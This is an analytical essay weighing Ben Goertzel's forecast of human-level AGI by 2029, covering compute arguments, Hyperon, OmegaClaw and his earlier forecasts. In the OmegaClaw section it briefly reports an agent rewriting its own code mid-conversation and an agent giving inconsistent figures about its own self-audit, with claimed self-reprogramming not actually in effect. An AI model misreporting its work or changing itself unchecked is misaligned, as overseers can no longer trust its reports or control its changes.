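At the recent rate of price decline, changing the brain estimate by a factor of 100, as Kurzweil did when he revised his from 10^16 to 10^14, moves the date by between 11 and 12 years. The shift would be about nine years at Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling, and 29 years at the slowest rate in a comparison table in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, one doubling every 4.4 years. Kurzweil thought such errors hardly mattered. In 2005 he calculated that an estimate too low by a factor of 1,000 would delay the Singularity, his name for the upheaval he expects around 2045, by only about eight years. At the recent rate, the delay would be 17 years.

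This argument is too imprecise to single out 2029. By most of these estimates, a billion dollars can already buy the necessary computing power. Carlsmith noted that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second in 2020. If hardware were the only obstacle, the largest AI companies would have had human-level AGI some time ago.

### From operations to abilities

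According to Epoch AI, one Nvidia H100, a chip that cost about $26,000 in 2025, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Carlsmith's best guess is that this is enough to match a person, but nobody has written software that lets a single H100 do so.

The nematode worm *C. elegans* is a simpler test of whether processing power brings ability. It has about 300 neurons, researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, and an ordinary computer can easily simulate it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes what modellers have achieved. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not the worm's full behaviour, which includes learning. A newer model, BAAIWorm, covers 136 of the neurons and moves in a realistic zigzag. The modellers lack data on how the neurons work, and a faster computer would not supply it.

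*CerebroSim* (2026) cites a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, that ran on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation did not produce anything that could do the thinking a person does.

None of this counts against building AGI without copying the brain. LLMs write essays and prove theorems without copying it, and the most efficient way to do a task may need far fewer operations than the brain uses. But the brain's operation count is then a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, since a different design could need many more operations or far fewer.

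Operations per second also leave out memory. Carlsmith gives the example of the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. He did not have the space, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the gap between arithmetic speed and memory has been growing. The chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory have taken more than three years to double. Over a decade, that means around 130 times the arithmetic speed but only about eight times the memory.

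Kurzweil's threshold is the computing power needed to run a brain-like system, but training one takes far more. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites took about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A machine able to run an AGI could therefore have far too little computing power to train one.

Today's models have probably had much more computing in training than a person gets in a lifetime, unless one also counts the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years. Astra's roughly 100,000 training processors would together perform that many in about three hours if each were as fast as an H100 and ran at full speed. Real training runs are less efficient but last far longer. Yet today's models still cannot retain what they learn on the job, which suggests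 that better methods are missing, rather than more computing.

### Whether spending can keep growing

Shapira asked Goertzel how Kurzweil could have known how hard people would try to build AGI. Goertzel answered that the data had this "already baked in", because past growth curves reflect people's habit of putting serious money into a technology only once it has proved itself in practice.

This is a reasonable defence of the curve for chip prices, which decades of investment in chip factories did shape. But that curve tracks only how much computing a dollar buys, not total spending. According to Epoch AI's figures, computing per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, while quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold. Together they multiplied the computing sold each quarter by roughly 40, mostly because of the extra spending. Kurzweil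 did assume that spending would grow. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he assumed the world's annual spending on computation would rise tenfold over 25 years, from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030.

The recent growth in spending on AI chips cannot last until Goertzel's deadline. If it did, buyers would be spending over $6 trillion a year in early 2029, about a fifth of the current annual output of the United States. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold each quarter would go from nearly quadrupling every year to growing by about 50% a year. That slowdown would come during the years the forecast covers. It would not rule out AGI by 2029, since the hardware already in place may be enough, but progress would depend more on better software.

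### Software and the "bitter lesson"

Kurzweil acknowledged that software was the weaker part of his case. In Edge's *The Singularity*, an early version of the argument, he said that most observers accepted the hardware forecast but that the software was "more controversial". AI Impacts quotes him as calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to be ready in time because brain scans were getting sharper and databases of brain research were doubling every year or so. But as AI Impacts objects, he never measured this progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready by 2029.

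The main advances in AI did not come from reverse-engineering the brain. Goertzel concedes that nobody foresaw how AI has developed, and that LLMs are neither built nor trained much like a brain. He defends a looser version of the premise, that cheaper computing lets people try more kinds of software until some of them work.

History supports this version of the argument. Kurzweil describes visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964, when Rosenblatt's neural network had a single layer. Rosenblatt already thought that stacking many layers would overcome its limits, but he died in 1971 without trying it. Networks with many layers became practical only in the 2010s, after the computing power a dollar buys had grown about 2.8 billion-fold since 1969. The idea thus came about half a century before the hardware that made it practical. But nobody in 1964 could have worked out from the price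 of computers which idea would succeed or when.

The best-known argument from computing power comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs because they plan as if computing power were fixed. Then computing gets cheaper, and programs that use methods such as search and learning overtake theirs. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because so much clever work becomes obsolete.

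Goertzel told Shapira that he accepts a weak reading of Sutton's essay, in which human-level intelligence needs large-scale computing. He said that Kurzweil and many others had taken this into account long before the essay. He rejects the strong reading, in which scale is all that anyone needs: "You can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems."

Goertzel gives two pieces of evidence. The first is the accidental release of some 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which showed how much hand-written software surrounds the LLM. He describes Claude Code as neural-symbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The second is Sutton's own research, which Goertzel says applies reinforcement learning on a larger scale and still suffers from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something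 new.

The Claude Code example is the weaker of the two. It shows, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also did, that a good product needs a lot of engineering around its model, but Sutton could answer that better models will make much of that code unnecessary. The example of forgetting is stronger, because a larger network trained in the same way may forget on a larger scale. Even so, it counts against a position that Sutton did not quite take. He recommends general methods that can discover the world's complexity for themselves, and people still have to invent those methods.

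Goertzel's answer to Sutton weakens his own use of Kurzweil's curve. If scale is necessary but not sufficient, the curve can at most show when people could afford the hardware to start experimenting with the right software, and by most estimates of the brain's computing power they already can. The date of human-level AGI then depends on how soon somebody finds that software. Goertzel is confident that this will happen soon because he thinks the ideas already exist in older AI research and mainly need combining.

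## What he thinks today's models lack, and how he would supply it

Goertzel does not expect a larger LLM to provide the software that AGI still lacks. He told Shapira that LLMs are weak at checking their reasoning against reality, at lasting memory and at creativity, and that they stop learning once their training ends. Hyperon is his group's attempt to fill these gaps. If he is right about them, his forecast requires someone to close them all by April 2029.

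### The gaps he names

Because an LLM learns to predict text that people have written, it can assign a false sentence as high a probability as a true one. Asked for the birthplace of an obscure poet, it can produce a plausible town without checking a record of births. Goertzel blames this lack of grounding for much of LLMs' hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods. Developers usually address the problem by connecting the LLM to an external program that can check its output. A coding agent, for example, runs the code it has written and uses any error message to try again. Goertzel agrees that this helps, but he thinks that adding such parts to an LLM "doesn't go far enough".

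He thinks today's models have inadequate memory for past events, long-term facts and the intermediate results of a long task. An LLM can hold information in its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and in its context window, which is the text it is working on. The weights are fixed after training, and when a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or summarise the early part.

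Products such as ChatGPT and Claude therefore save notes outside the model. A common method turns each note into a long list of numbers, called a vector embedding, so that notes with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then fetches the notes whose lists are most similar to the current question's list. This finds notes on the right subject, but it can miss who did what, in which order and why.

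Ordinary engineering has nonetheless achieved a lot with frozen models. A reader of Goertzel's blog who built an agent on Claude Code found that layered memory files were "functionally useful for multi-day projects", but not true episodic memory. The reader thought sustained reasoning was the harder problem. Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 is further evidence, since it depended partly on preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

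On creativity, Goertzel says that LLMs "in a shallow way recombine what was fed into them". One plausible reason is that a model trained to predict existing text isn't rewarded for an idea nobody has had. Newer training methods weaken this argument, because developers now also reward models for solving hard problems by any method that works. People also invent most things by recombining what they know, so Goertzel's criticism depends on the models' recombination being shallow.

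The last gap is continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. An LLM can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context window, but its weights do not change, so it loses the pattern when the conversation ends. Goertzel contrasts this with the brain, where learning and use are "all tangled up with each other". Developers freeze their models largely because further training damages what they already know.

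### Why a network forgets

A very small network can show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a spam filter looks for two words, "free" and "museum". Each word has a weight that starts at 0, and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the words in it. Spam should score 1 and ordinary mail 0.

In the first batch of training messages, every message contains only "free" and is spam, so training raises the weight of "free" to 1. In the second batch, every message contains both "free" and "museum", perhaps because a museum is announcing free entry, and all of them are ordinary mail. They score 1 but should score 0. Because both words appear in every message, the standard training rule lowers both weights by the same amount, until "free" is at 0.5 and "museum" is at −0.5. The museum's messages now score 0, but the old spam scores 0.5, halfway between spam and ordinary mail.

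Weights of 1 and −1 would let the filter classify every message in both batches correctly, and alternating between the batches during training would produce those weights. The filter forgot because nothing in the second batch preserved what it had learned from the first. An LLM has billions of weights, but many skills share each one, so training on a new subject can disturb old skills in the same way.

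Mixing old examples with new ones works well against forgetting when a developer retrains a model every few months. It works much less well for a system that should learn from every conversation, because the system would have to retrain on a lot of old material for each small lesson. Researchers have also tried protecting the weights that matter most to old tasks, but this limits how much the model can change to learn new ones.

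The leading LLMs still work with frozen weights, though there are signs of progress. A contributor to the online discussion *Predictive Processing* cites 2026 work by Tiwari and colleagues in which a change of architecture could let an LLM update its weights without catastrophic forgetting or a decline in its ability to learn. The contributor also assumes that a database of notes cannot replace such updates, because learning has to change the model's own predictions.

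### Hyperon's shared store of knowledge

Hyperon is the latest in a line of systems that began with Webmind. Webmind's agents, spread across many machines, were too demanding for 1990s technology. Its successor, Novamente, put all knowledge in one central store, and large parts of it became the open-source OpenCog in 2008. OpenCog proved hard to use and to scale up. When two developers connected it to Torch, a neural-network library, it ran considerably slower than ordinary neural-network software. Around 2020 the team considered rebuilding OpenCog almost from scratch. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the result.

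Hyperon is built around the Atomspace, a kind of network called a metagraph. In an ordinary network of facts, each link joins two items, such as "Socrates" and "human". A link in a metagraph can join any number of items and can also point to another link. The system can therefore store the statement that Socrates was human, along with who believed it, when and on what evidence. Every part of Hyperon reads from and writes to the Atomspace. When one method gets stuck on a problem, another should be able to take over, which Goertzel's group calls cognitive synergy.

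The group wrote a programming language, MeTTa, to work on the Atomspace. MeTTa programs are part of the Atomspace, so a program can search and rewrite other programs, including itself. The basic operation is pattern matching, and a dollar sign marks an unknown. In one of the paper's examples, the Atomspace contains the rule `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))`. The query `(Implies (Human Socrates) $y)` matches this rule if $x is Socrates, which makes $y `(Mortal Socrates)`.

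This flexibility can cause code to break. *OpenCog Hyperon* describes a developer who had used a comma to mean a pair, and whose code stopped working when the comma acquired a special meaning in the language.

Most everyday knowledge is uncertain, so Hyperon also uses probabilistic logic. Suppose that 90% of the croaking animals in a pond are frogs, that 80% of frogs are green and that 10% of other animals are. If croaking gives no further clue to colour, the probability that a croaking animal is green is:

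0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A second number measures how much evidence the first is based on, because a rate based on five frogs is less reliable than one based on five thousand.

Goertzel would use program evolution to produce ideas that nobody has put into the store. The computer generates many small programs, scores them on a task, keeps the best, and then alters and combines those to make the next generation. He said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* that this method had never been tested fairly. In the 1990s he calculated the ideal number of competing programs for various problems, and it was always orders of magnitude more than his computers could handle. He expects evolution and logic to improve with scale as neural networks did.

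In this design, the LLM is an "amazing knowledge oracle" that other parts consult. It also removes an old obstacle to logic-based AI, which was that researchers had to type in common sense by hand, one formula at a time. Goertzel thought this absurd even as a student. An LLM can now translate ordinary sentences into trillions of logical formulas.

Goertzel acknowledges that this creates a new difficulty. A trillion statements can form about 10^24 pairs, and most yield no useful conclusion, so a reasoning system needs a way to choose the few that matter. People do this without noticing, but logic-based AI has never done it well on a large scale.

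### One query through the system

Suppose an agent of this kind has been helping survey a pond, and its user asks which of last week's animals is green. The facts about Fritz below come from the Hyperon paper, and the loop follows *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a developers' guide to Goertzel's newest agent.

1. The question enters the agent's working memory, and the agent selects a skill to deal with it.
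2. The LLM translates the question into a MeTTa expression, `(green $x)`.
3. The MeTTa interpreter searches the Atomspace for rules about green things. It finds that anything that is a frog is green, and that anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog.
4. The interpreter looks for an animal that does both. It finds Fritz, so $x is Fritz.
5. The LLM turns this result into an English sentence.
6. The agent stores the question, the answer and the rules behind it, so that it can explain the answer a month later.

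If the user asks about Sam, for whom the store has no such facts, the calculation stops at "Sam croaks and Sam eats flies". The agent then has an exact list of the missing facts and can search the internet for them, whereas an LLM on its own might guess.

The design still depends on the LLM in steps 2 and 5. If the translation is wrong, the system will reason validly from a wrong premise. The rule in step 3 is also false, since many frogs are brown. Reasoning from the Atomspace ties an answer to recorded statements, which is an improvement, but someone or something still has to check that those statements are true.

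### Predictive coding in place of backpropagation

The Atomspace can take in a new fact without overwriting an old one, but the weights of the LLM beside it stay fixed. Goertzel told Shapira that a breakthrough to human-level AGI would probably need a better LLM as well. He blames many of the limits of today's models on backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. It measures the error at the network's output and carries it back through every layer to work out how much each weight contributed.

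Predictive coding, which comes from a theory of the brain, spreads the error differently. Take a chain of three units, an input, a hidden unit and an output, with both weights equal to 1. An input of 1 gives an output of 1, but suppose the correct output is 2. Predictive coding holds the input at 1 and the output at 2, and lets the hidden unit x settle wherever the total mismatch, called the energy, is smallest:

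E = ½(x − 1)² + ½(2 − x)²

The minimum is at x = 1.5. The output error of 1 has become two errors of 0.5, one on each side of the hidden unit, and each weight changes according to the error next to it. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) stresses that updates needing only neighbouring information suit chips on which many parts work independently.

It is less clear why this should prevent forgetting. In the spam filter, which has no hidden units, predictive coding would change the weights exactly as the standard rule does, so the filter would forget just as much. Goertzel's collaborators have released a software library for the method. TrueAGI's *FabricPC*, which describes the library, states that predictive coding is equivalent to backpropagation under certain conditions, and it lists new learning rules for continual learning only as a potential benefit.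 It also says that the method is slower on standard hardware and that support for transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, is "in progress".

*Lifelong Neural Predictive Coding* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2022) proposes a new architecture that combines predictive coding with other changes and is meant to learn "cumulatively online without forgetting". In *ActPC-Geom* (2025), Goertzel sketches a transformer that would adjust its weights during use. He proposes to speed up the learning with information geometry, which treats differences between probability distributions as distances, and calls the approach "speculative". The companion design in *ActPC-Chem* (2024) extends predictive coding to symbolic programs, and its proposal for joining the parts mathematically is also a hypothesis.

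The best measurements come from outside his group. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) report that predictive coding networks get worse beyond roughly seven layers, because the error stays near the output and the early layers learn almost nothing. For comparison, GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020.

Their solution is to loop a short network so that signals can pass many times through the same hidden layers, of which there are at most four. One version solved 99.3% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles. They also trained a language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia. The model performed as well as a looped network of the same size trained by another method. No one had tested predictive coding on larger language datasets, and today's LLMs are trained on at least ten thousand times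 as much text.

For now, Goertzel plans to keep an LLM already trained with backpropagation and use predictive coding only for the later stage in which the model learns from rewards. The weights could then change as an agent works with its user. This might need far less scale than training a whole LLM with predictive coding, but he has not yet reported a working version.

### OmegaClaw, and what anyone has measured

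OmegaClaw is the part of the programme that people can already use. It is modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that gave its name to a category of agents called "claws". Willison (2026) writes that claws generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and can schedule tasks as well as follow direct instructions. Goertzel liked OpenClaw but thought its code "a horrible mess", and challenged his colleague Patrick Hammer to write a better version in MeTTa. The core of the resulting program is about 200 lines long. According to its documentation, *OmegaClaw Core*, it runs in a continuous loop, manages its own goals and keeps a record of its reasoning that people can inspect.

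The agent can also rewrite its own code during a conversation. Goertzel told Shapira that it sometimes disabled itself by doing so, and sometimes misunderstood a request and did "the wrong dumb thing". The team then had the agent make a copy of itself and try each modification on the copy.

*Wild Times in the AGI Lab* gives Goertzel's fullest account of what impresses him. He and several LLMs wrote a 30-page mathematical paper on honesty for an OmegaClaw agent the team calls Max Botnick. The agent objected that a mind divided into compartments cannot detect its own hidden contradictions, and cited an earlier test in which most of its recorded beliefs about itself proved inflated. Goertzel agreed with the objection and added a theorem to address it.

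This is impressive criticism but weak evidence of reliable memory. The agent first said that five out of seven beliefs were inflated and that a colleague had exposed all five. Later it said the colleague had exposed two out of seven, and it used that figure in the new theorem. But the theorem required the share of hidden errors that were exposed, which would be all of them by the agent's first account, or two fifths if there were five errors and the colleague found two. Goertzel does not mention the discrepancy.

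Goertzel says in his subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself accordingly. In the exchange he reproduces, the agent had built and tested the new checks, but they were not yet running in its main loop.

Goertzel acknowledges that the agent uses little of Hyperon. He describes the symbolic layer as thin, and the agent still lacks a good way to choose lines of reasoning, a method for forming new concepts, and predictive coding. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (Goertzel, 2026) proposes speeding up the work with an "OmegaHive", in which many agents would write and test code for AGI.

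None of this is a measured advance. The Hyperon paper describes a design at a high level, and Goertzel conceded to Shapira that OmegaClaw's advantage does not necessarily show on benchmarks. He pointed out that ChatGPT was not the best system on any benchmark either when it came out. But millions of people outside OpenAI soon found ChatGPT useful, whereas the praise for OmegaClaw comes mainly from its makers.

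In a simple, fair test, two agents could run the same LLM for several weeks, one with the Atomspace and one with ordinary notes, and outsiders could compare how well each remembered corrections and past decisions. OmegaClaw's code is public, so anyone could do this.

### The proofs of November 2026

In November 2026, while Goertzel's group was building these parts, LLM-based systems proved two of the most famous open statements in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He and his co-authors had thought such proofs very difficult for LLMs. They wrote in 2023 that LLMs struggled with the long chains of reasoning behind "groundbreaking mathematical theorems", partly because LLMs mostly recycle existing knowledge.

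Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of two conjectures on 23 November. One was the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. If all of these points, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie where Riemann thought, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. The other was VP ≠ VNP, which compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look almost alike, but large determinants are easy to compute, and the proof establishes that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

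The change was fast. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that had failed by August, although the model improved a longstanding bound on a related question. That month, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", an assessment that held for about three months.

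Goertzel would probably repeat a defence he had already given Shapira. He said the key to using LLMs in mathematics was to combine them with a formal verifier, a program that checks every step of a proof. On this view, the credit belongs to a hybrid of the kind he recommends. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP do come with versions for Lean, the best-known proof checker.

This defence answers the point about grounding well but the point about creativity poorly. Lean can show that a step does not follow, but it cannot supply the idea for a better one, so the ideas had to come from the LLM and the search built around it. The defence also weakens his claim that attaching parts to an LLM is not enough, because in this case an LLM with attached parts got as far as the Riemann hypothesis.

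The defence has even less support in physics, because formal checkers cover little of the field. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested Astra on 50 research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The calculations were unpublished, so Astra cannot have copied the answers. It got the right final answer on 49. Several answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the human solutions contained errors.

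Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a smaller case of recombination, in which an LLM solved a problem by using a formula well known in related parts of mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and nobody had thought of that formula. The model's proof was badly written, and an expert had to interpret it. The proof combined things that people already knew, but the combination doesn't seem shallow, since specialists had missed it for decades.

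Goertzel could fall back on a stronger idea of creativity. In *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, Aschieri distinguishes analytic intelligence, which solves problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, from synthetic intelligence, which creates general new concepts that are worthwhile in themselves. Aschieri thinks frontier models have plenty of analytic intelligence but questions whether they have synthetic intelligence. The November theorems and the physics calculations don't resolve this, because they all answered questions that people had already asked. But this is a much narrower criticism than Goertzel's, and it leaves out most of what working scientists do. His remark that nobody in the industry is trying to solve creativity also now looks wrong.

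### Whether LLMs lead to AGI

The case that scaling and some additional engineering are enough is stronger at the end of 2026 than it was when Goertzel gave his forecast. Limits that critics had called fundamental were overcome within months, without Hyperon. Continual learning is still the weak point, since even a bigger network can forget what it learned earlier if it trains only on new material. Supporters can reply that a model with a very long context window and excellent notes may not need to change its weights. Whether they are right depends on whether consulting notes can replace practice. Notes are enough for a fact or a correction, but a person can't play the violin just by having notes on how to do it.

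Others think LLMs are a diversion. The Hyperon paper puts Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus in this group. LeCun has long argued that predicting words cannot teach a machine how the physical world behaves, and he favours systems that learn by predicting what will happen in video and other sensory data. François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, fears that LLMs have drawn the field away from better ideas. He has said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

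The results in mathematics and physics are evidence that LLMs can be useful for hard reasoning. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's argument, because a system that can prove theorems may still be unable to find the coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Goertzel places himself between these camps. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he said that most big technology companies would build an AGI around a central LLM, adding memory, logic and evolution to it. He does not expect such a system to generalise beyond its experience the way people do. He wants something "more flexible and more introspective" at the centre, with the LLM as one of several parts that feed into it.

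The podcast's host, Gus Docker, objected that the first AGI would more probably come from one simple method used on a very large scale. Goertzel replied that inventors usually begin by cobbling together whatever they have, and that the elegant version comes later. This has happened often in the history of technology but less often in recent AI, where the biggest gains of the past decade came from making one fairly simple kind of network larger and larger.

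His middle view is, in its general form, the most reasonable of the three, because the best systems of 2026 already combine an LLM with external memory, tools and sometimes a proof checker. But the evidence does not yet favour his choice of what to put at the centre. OmegaClaw itself still relies mostly on its LLM. He also told Docker that the difference between AI methods is "almost a matter of culture" rather than of mathematics. If so, companies that keep adding memory and logic to LLMs may arrive at much the same design.

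Goertzel also told Shapira that he thinks he can reach AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government. Nothing his group has published supports that. His forecast doesn't require him to get there first, but it does require somebody to solve continual learning in a system as capable as today's best LLMs. Goertzel expects this soon because his team and others have been building prototypes for a long time. But the idea of many-layered neural networks existed for decades before it worked, so prototypes are very little evidence about whether the solution will come by 2029.

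## His earlier forecasts and what became of them

Goertzel has thought before that the parts of a thinking machine already existed and mainly needed to be combined. He has been predicting when such a machine would arrive since at least April 2001. The table lists his forecasts as calendar years, counted from when he made them.

| When he spoke | Forecast | Calendar years | Condition | State in December 2026 |
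|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | A first version in 9 to 24 months, and one competitive with humans a couple of years later | 2004–2005 | Funding for his team | Passed |
| 2006 | "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" | 2016 | A real effort | Passed |
| Early 2007 | Five years, with his own Novamente system | 2012 | Enough funding, and everything going right | Passed |
| Early 2007 | 2020, by the methods of computer science | 2020 | Concerted funding | Passed |
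| Early 2007 | Around 2040, by imitating the brain | 2040 | None | Open |
| About 2007 | Human-level AGI in ten years | 2017 | "If We Really, Really Try" | Passed |
| 2020 | Five to seven years, with his own project | 2025–2027 | Reasonable funding | Nearly over |
| 2020 | Five to twenty years | 2025–2040 | None | Open |
| May 2023 | "Years rather than decades" | No date | None | Open |
| Early 2024 | Three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | 2027–2032 | None | Open |
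| Late 2024 | Three to five years | 2027–2029 | None | Open |
| About mid-2025 | Two to seven years | 2027–2032 | None | Open |
| January 2026 | Best guess 2027–28 | 2027–2028 | None | Open |
| April 2026 | Two to three years | April 2028–April 2029 | None | Open |
| About May 2026 | As little as 12 to 18 months, but easily 36 to 48 | 2027–2030 | None | Open |
| By June 2026 | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 2027–2032 | None | Open |

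All five deadlines that have passed came with conditions. The forecasts since 2023 have none, and not one of them has come due.

### "Almost there" at Webmind

In April 2001, just after his company Webmind closed, Goertzel forecast in *Webmind* (2001) that his team could finish the first version of its AI in 9 to 24 months if somebody paid for the work. He expected this version to know what it was, hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience, but to be much stupider than people overall. He thought a version that could compete with people might follow within a couple of years, and a dramatically smarter one a few years after that.

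In the same month, Goertzel (2001) wrote a more personal account, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*. In it he admits that real machine intelligence had taken longer than he first projected, and describes how he became so confident. By 1999 the team had separate modules for reasoning, language and learning, and as these began to work together he thought real intelligence was very close. Then the growing complexity strained the code, and the team rewrote the core from scratch. Towards the end of 2000 he again thought they had almost succeeded.

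Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first to run all the modules together. It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. Its behaviour also depended on hundreds of settings that affected one another, and the team could not find the right values because experiments took so long. An engineer then recoded the essential part of the 750,000-line program in about 5,000 lines, which gave Goertzel "a whole new burst of optimism". He called the machine three-quarters finished.

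In the essay's last section, Goertzel imagines a conversation between a financier and engineers who have built a rocket and need only put on the nosecone. "And then what?" the financier asks. "Then you'll have to rebuild something else." Goertzel sympathizes with the engineers, but his own history of the project supports the financier. The team could estimate the work it knew about, but not the problems that appeared only when the parts ran together, and each round of assembly produced new ones. One of his programmers was even more optimistic than Goertzel. He was going home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine by himself, and thought it would take three months.

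Goertzel's reasoning for his present forecast is similar. He expects AGI soon partly because he thinks the necessary ideas have existed for decades and people only need to integrate them. At Webmind, the schedule failed twice at the integration stage.

The 2001 forecast is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's statement to Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 from the start. Kurzweil's date depended on hardware that was then nearly two decades away. But Goertzel wrote in 2001 that computers were, for the first time, "barely adequate" for a complete AI system, and he expected to match human intelligence on them by about 2005.

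### Ten years, "if we really, really try"

Goertzel's next forecasts allowed more time. In its coverage of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, the magazine The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he recalled a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said he now had seven years left. He therefore kept to 2016 instead of restarting the ten years. The reporter added that the ten years had applied only if people really tried.

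In a talk published early in 2007, Goertzel (2007) distinguished two routes. He expected imitating the brain to take until around 2040, because neuroscientists did not understand the higher parts of thinking. He thought designing a mind using computer science was riskier but could be much faster. With concerted funding, it might succeed by 2020, a year he said he had chosen not quite at random and that had "a nice ring to it". If Novamente got enough money and everything went right, it might take only five years. Novamente was then about 40 per cent built and had three people working on it full time.

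Around the same time, he was giving dates of 2012, 2016 or 2017, and 2020, depending on who did the work and how hard they tried. He introduced the 2007 dates as a "potshot" at Kurzweil's predictions. They are consistent with what he told Shapira if his 2029 estimate assumed that the world carried on as usual and his 2020 estimate assumed a special effort. He also warned the audience that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft could not say how long the next version of Windows would take.

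Shapira told Goertzel that he had been about a decade early. Goertzel replied that the full title of his talks from those years was "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and that humanity certainly had not tried. The people who controlled the money took no interest until ChatGPT appeared. Shapira conceded the point.

Goertzel is right as a matter of logic. A forecast that "if people do A, B will happen by 2017" fails only if people do A and B does not happen. If nobody does A, the forecast is untested, and a forecasting tournament would normally cancel the question. But forecasters get no credit for a cancelled question, so he cannot count the talks as evidence that he understood how long AGI would take.

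He never said how much effort would count as really trying, which is the harder problem. If he had said in 2007 that AGI would arrive by 2017 provided governments spent a billion dollars a year on it from 2008, anyone could have checked whether the money appeared, and the forecast could have failed. Without a figure, he can always call the effort too small. The condition for Novamente was even weaker because it included "everything went right", so a failure would show only that something went wrong.

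Webmind provides some evidence on whether effort was what was missing, though it was a small attempt. At its peak the company employed 130 people, about 50 of them scientists and engineers on the AI project. After three and a half years, their program was too slow to be taught. Goertzel has since said that five years of secure funding would have helped. It might have, but slow software and untuned settings were technical problems as well as financial ones.

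Large companies' attempts to build AGI have since provided a better test of the forecast. GPT-6 Astra, the system with the strongest claim to be near AGI, was trained on more than 100,000 processors. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months, the same computing would have cost about 180 times as much in 2016. Meeting the ten-year forecast would therefore have required either a budget that nobody could have raised or a much cheaper route to AGI than the one the companies took. Goertzel believes in such a route but has yet to demonstrate it, so the forecast was probably too optimistic even with its condition.

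### The forecast of 2020

Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* quotes a 2020 interview in which Goertzel told the AI analyst Kathleen Walch that human-level AGI was between five and twenty years away. He said it was fairly probable that his own company could get there in five to seven years if it could "accumulate reasonable funding". The longer range is still open, since it runs to 2040, while the shorter one ends in 2027.

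When it does, the same argument about whether he had reasonable funding could begin again. Critics could point out that the market valued his alliance's tokens at billions of dollars in 2024. He could fairly reply that a token's market value is not a research budget, and that little of it ever reached his programmers.

In the same interview, Goertzel made a forecast about methods, and that one went badly. He expected progress with deep neural networks to stall fairly soon, which would turn researchers towards general intelligence. He thought Google, Microsoft and their partners were spending their resources on "intellectual dead ends". Instead, deep neural networks became the basis of nearly everything that has made AGI seem close, including the mathematical proofs of November 2026.

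If AGI arrives in 2028 and descends mainly from LLMs, Goertzel will have been right about the date but wrong, in 2020, about how the field would get there. He would deserve more credit than if he had been wrong about both, but the correct date would look more like luck, or reliance on Kurzweil's curve, than insight into the problem.

He has revised this view somewhat. In early 2024 he told Koetsier that transformers might make up 20 per cent of an eventual AGI, "not 90% but also not 1%", and that this estimate was open to revision. He also admitted that he had not quite foreseen how large an economic effect AI could have without being AGI.

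### The same years since 2024

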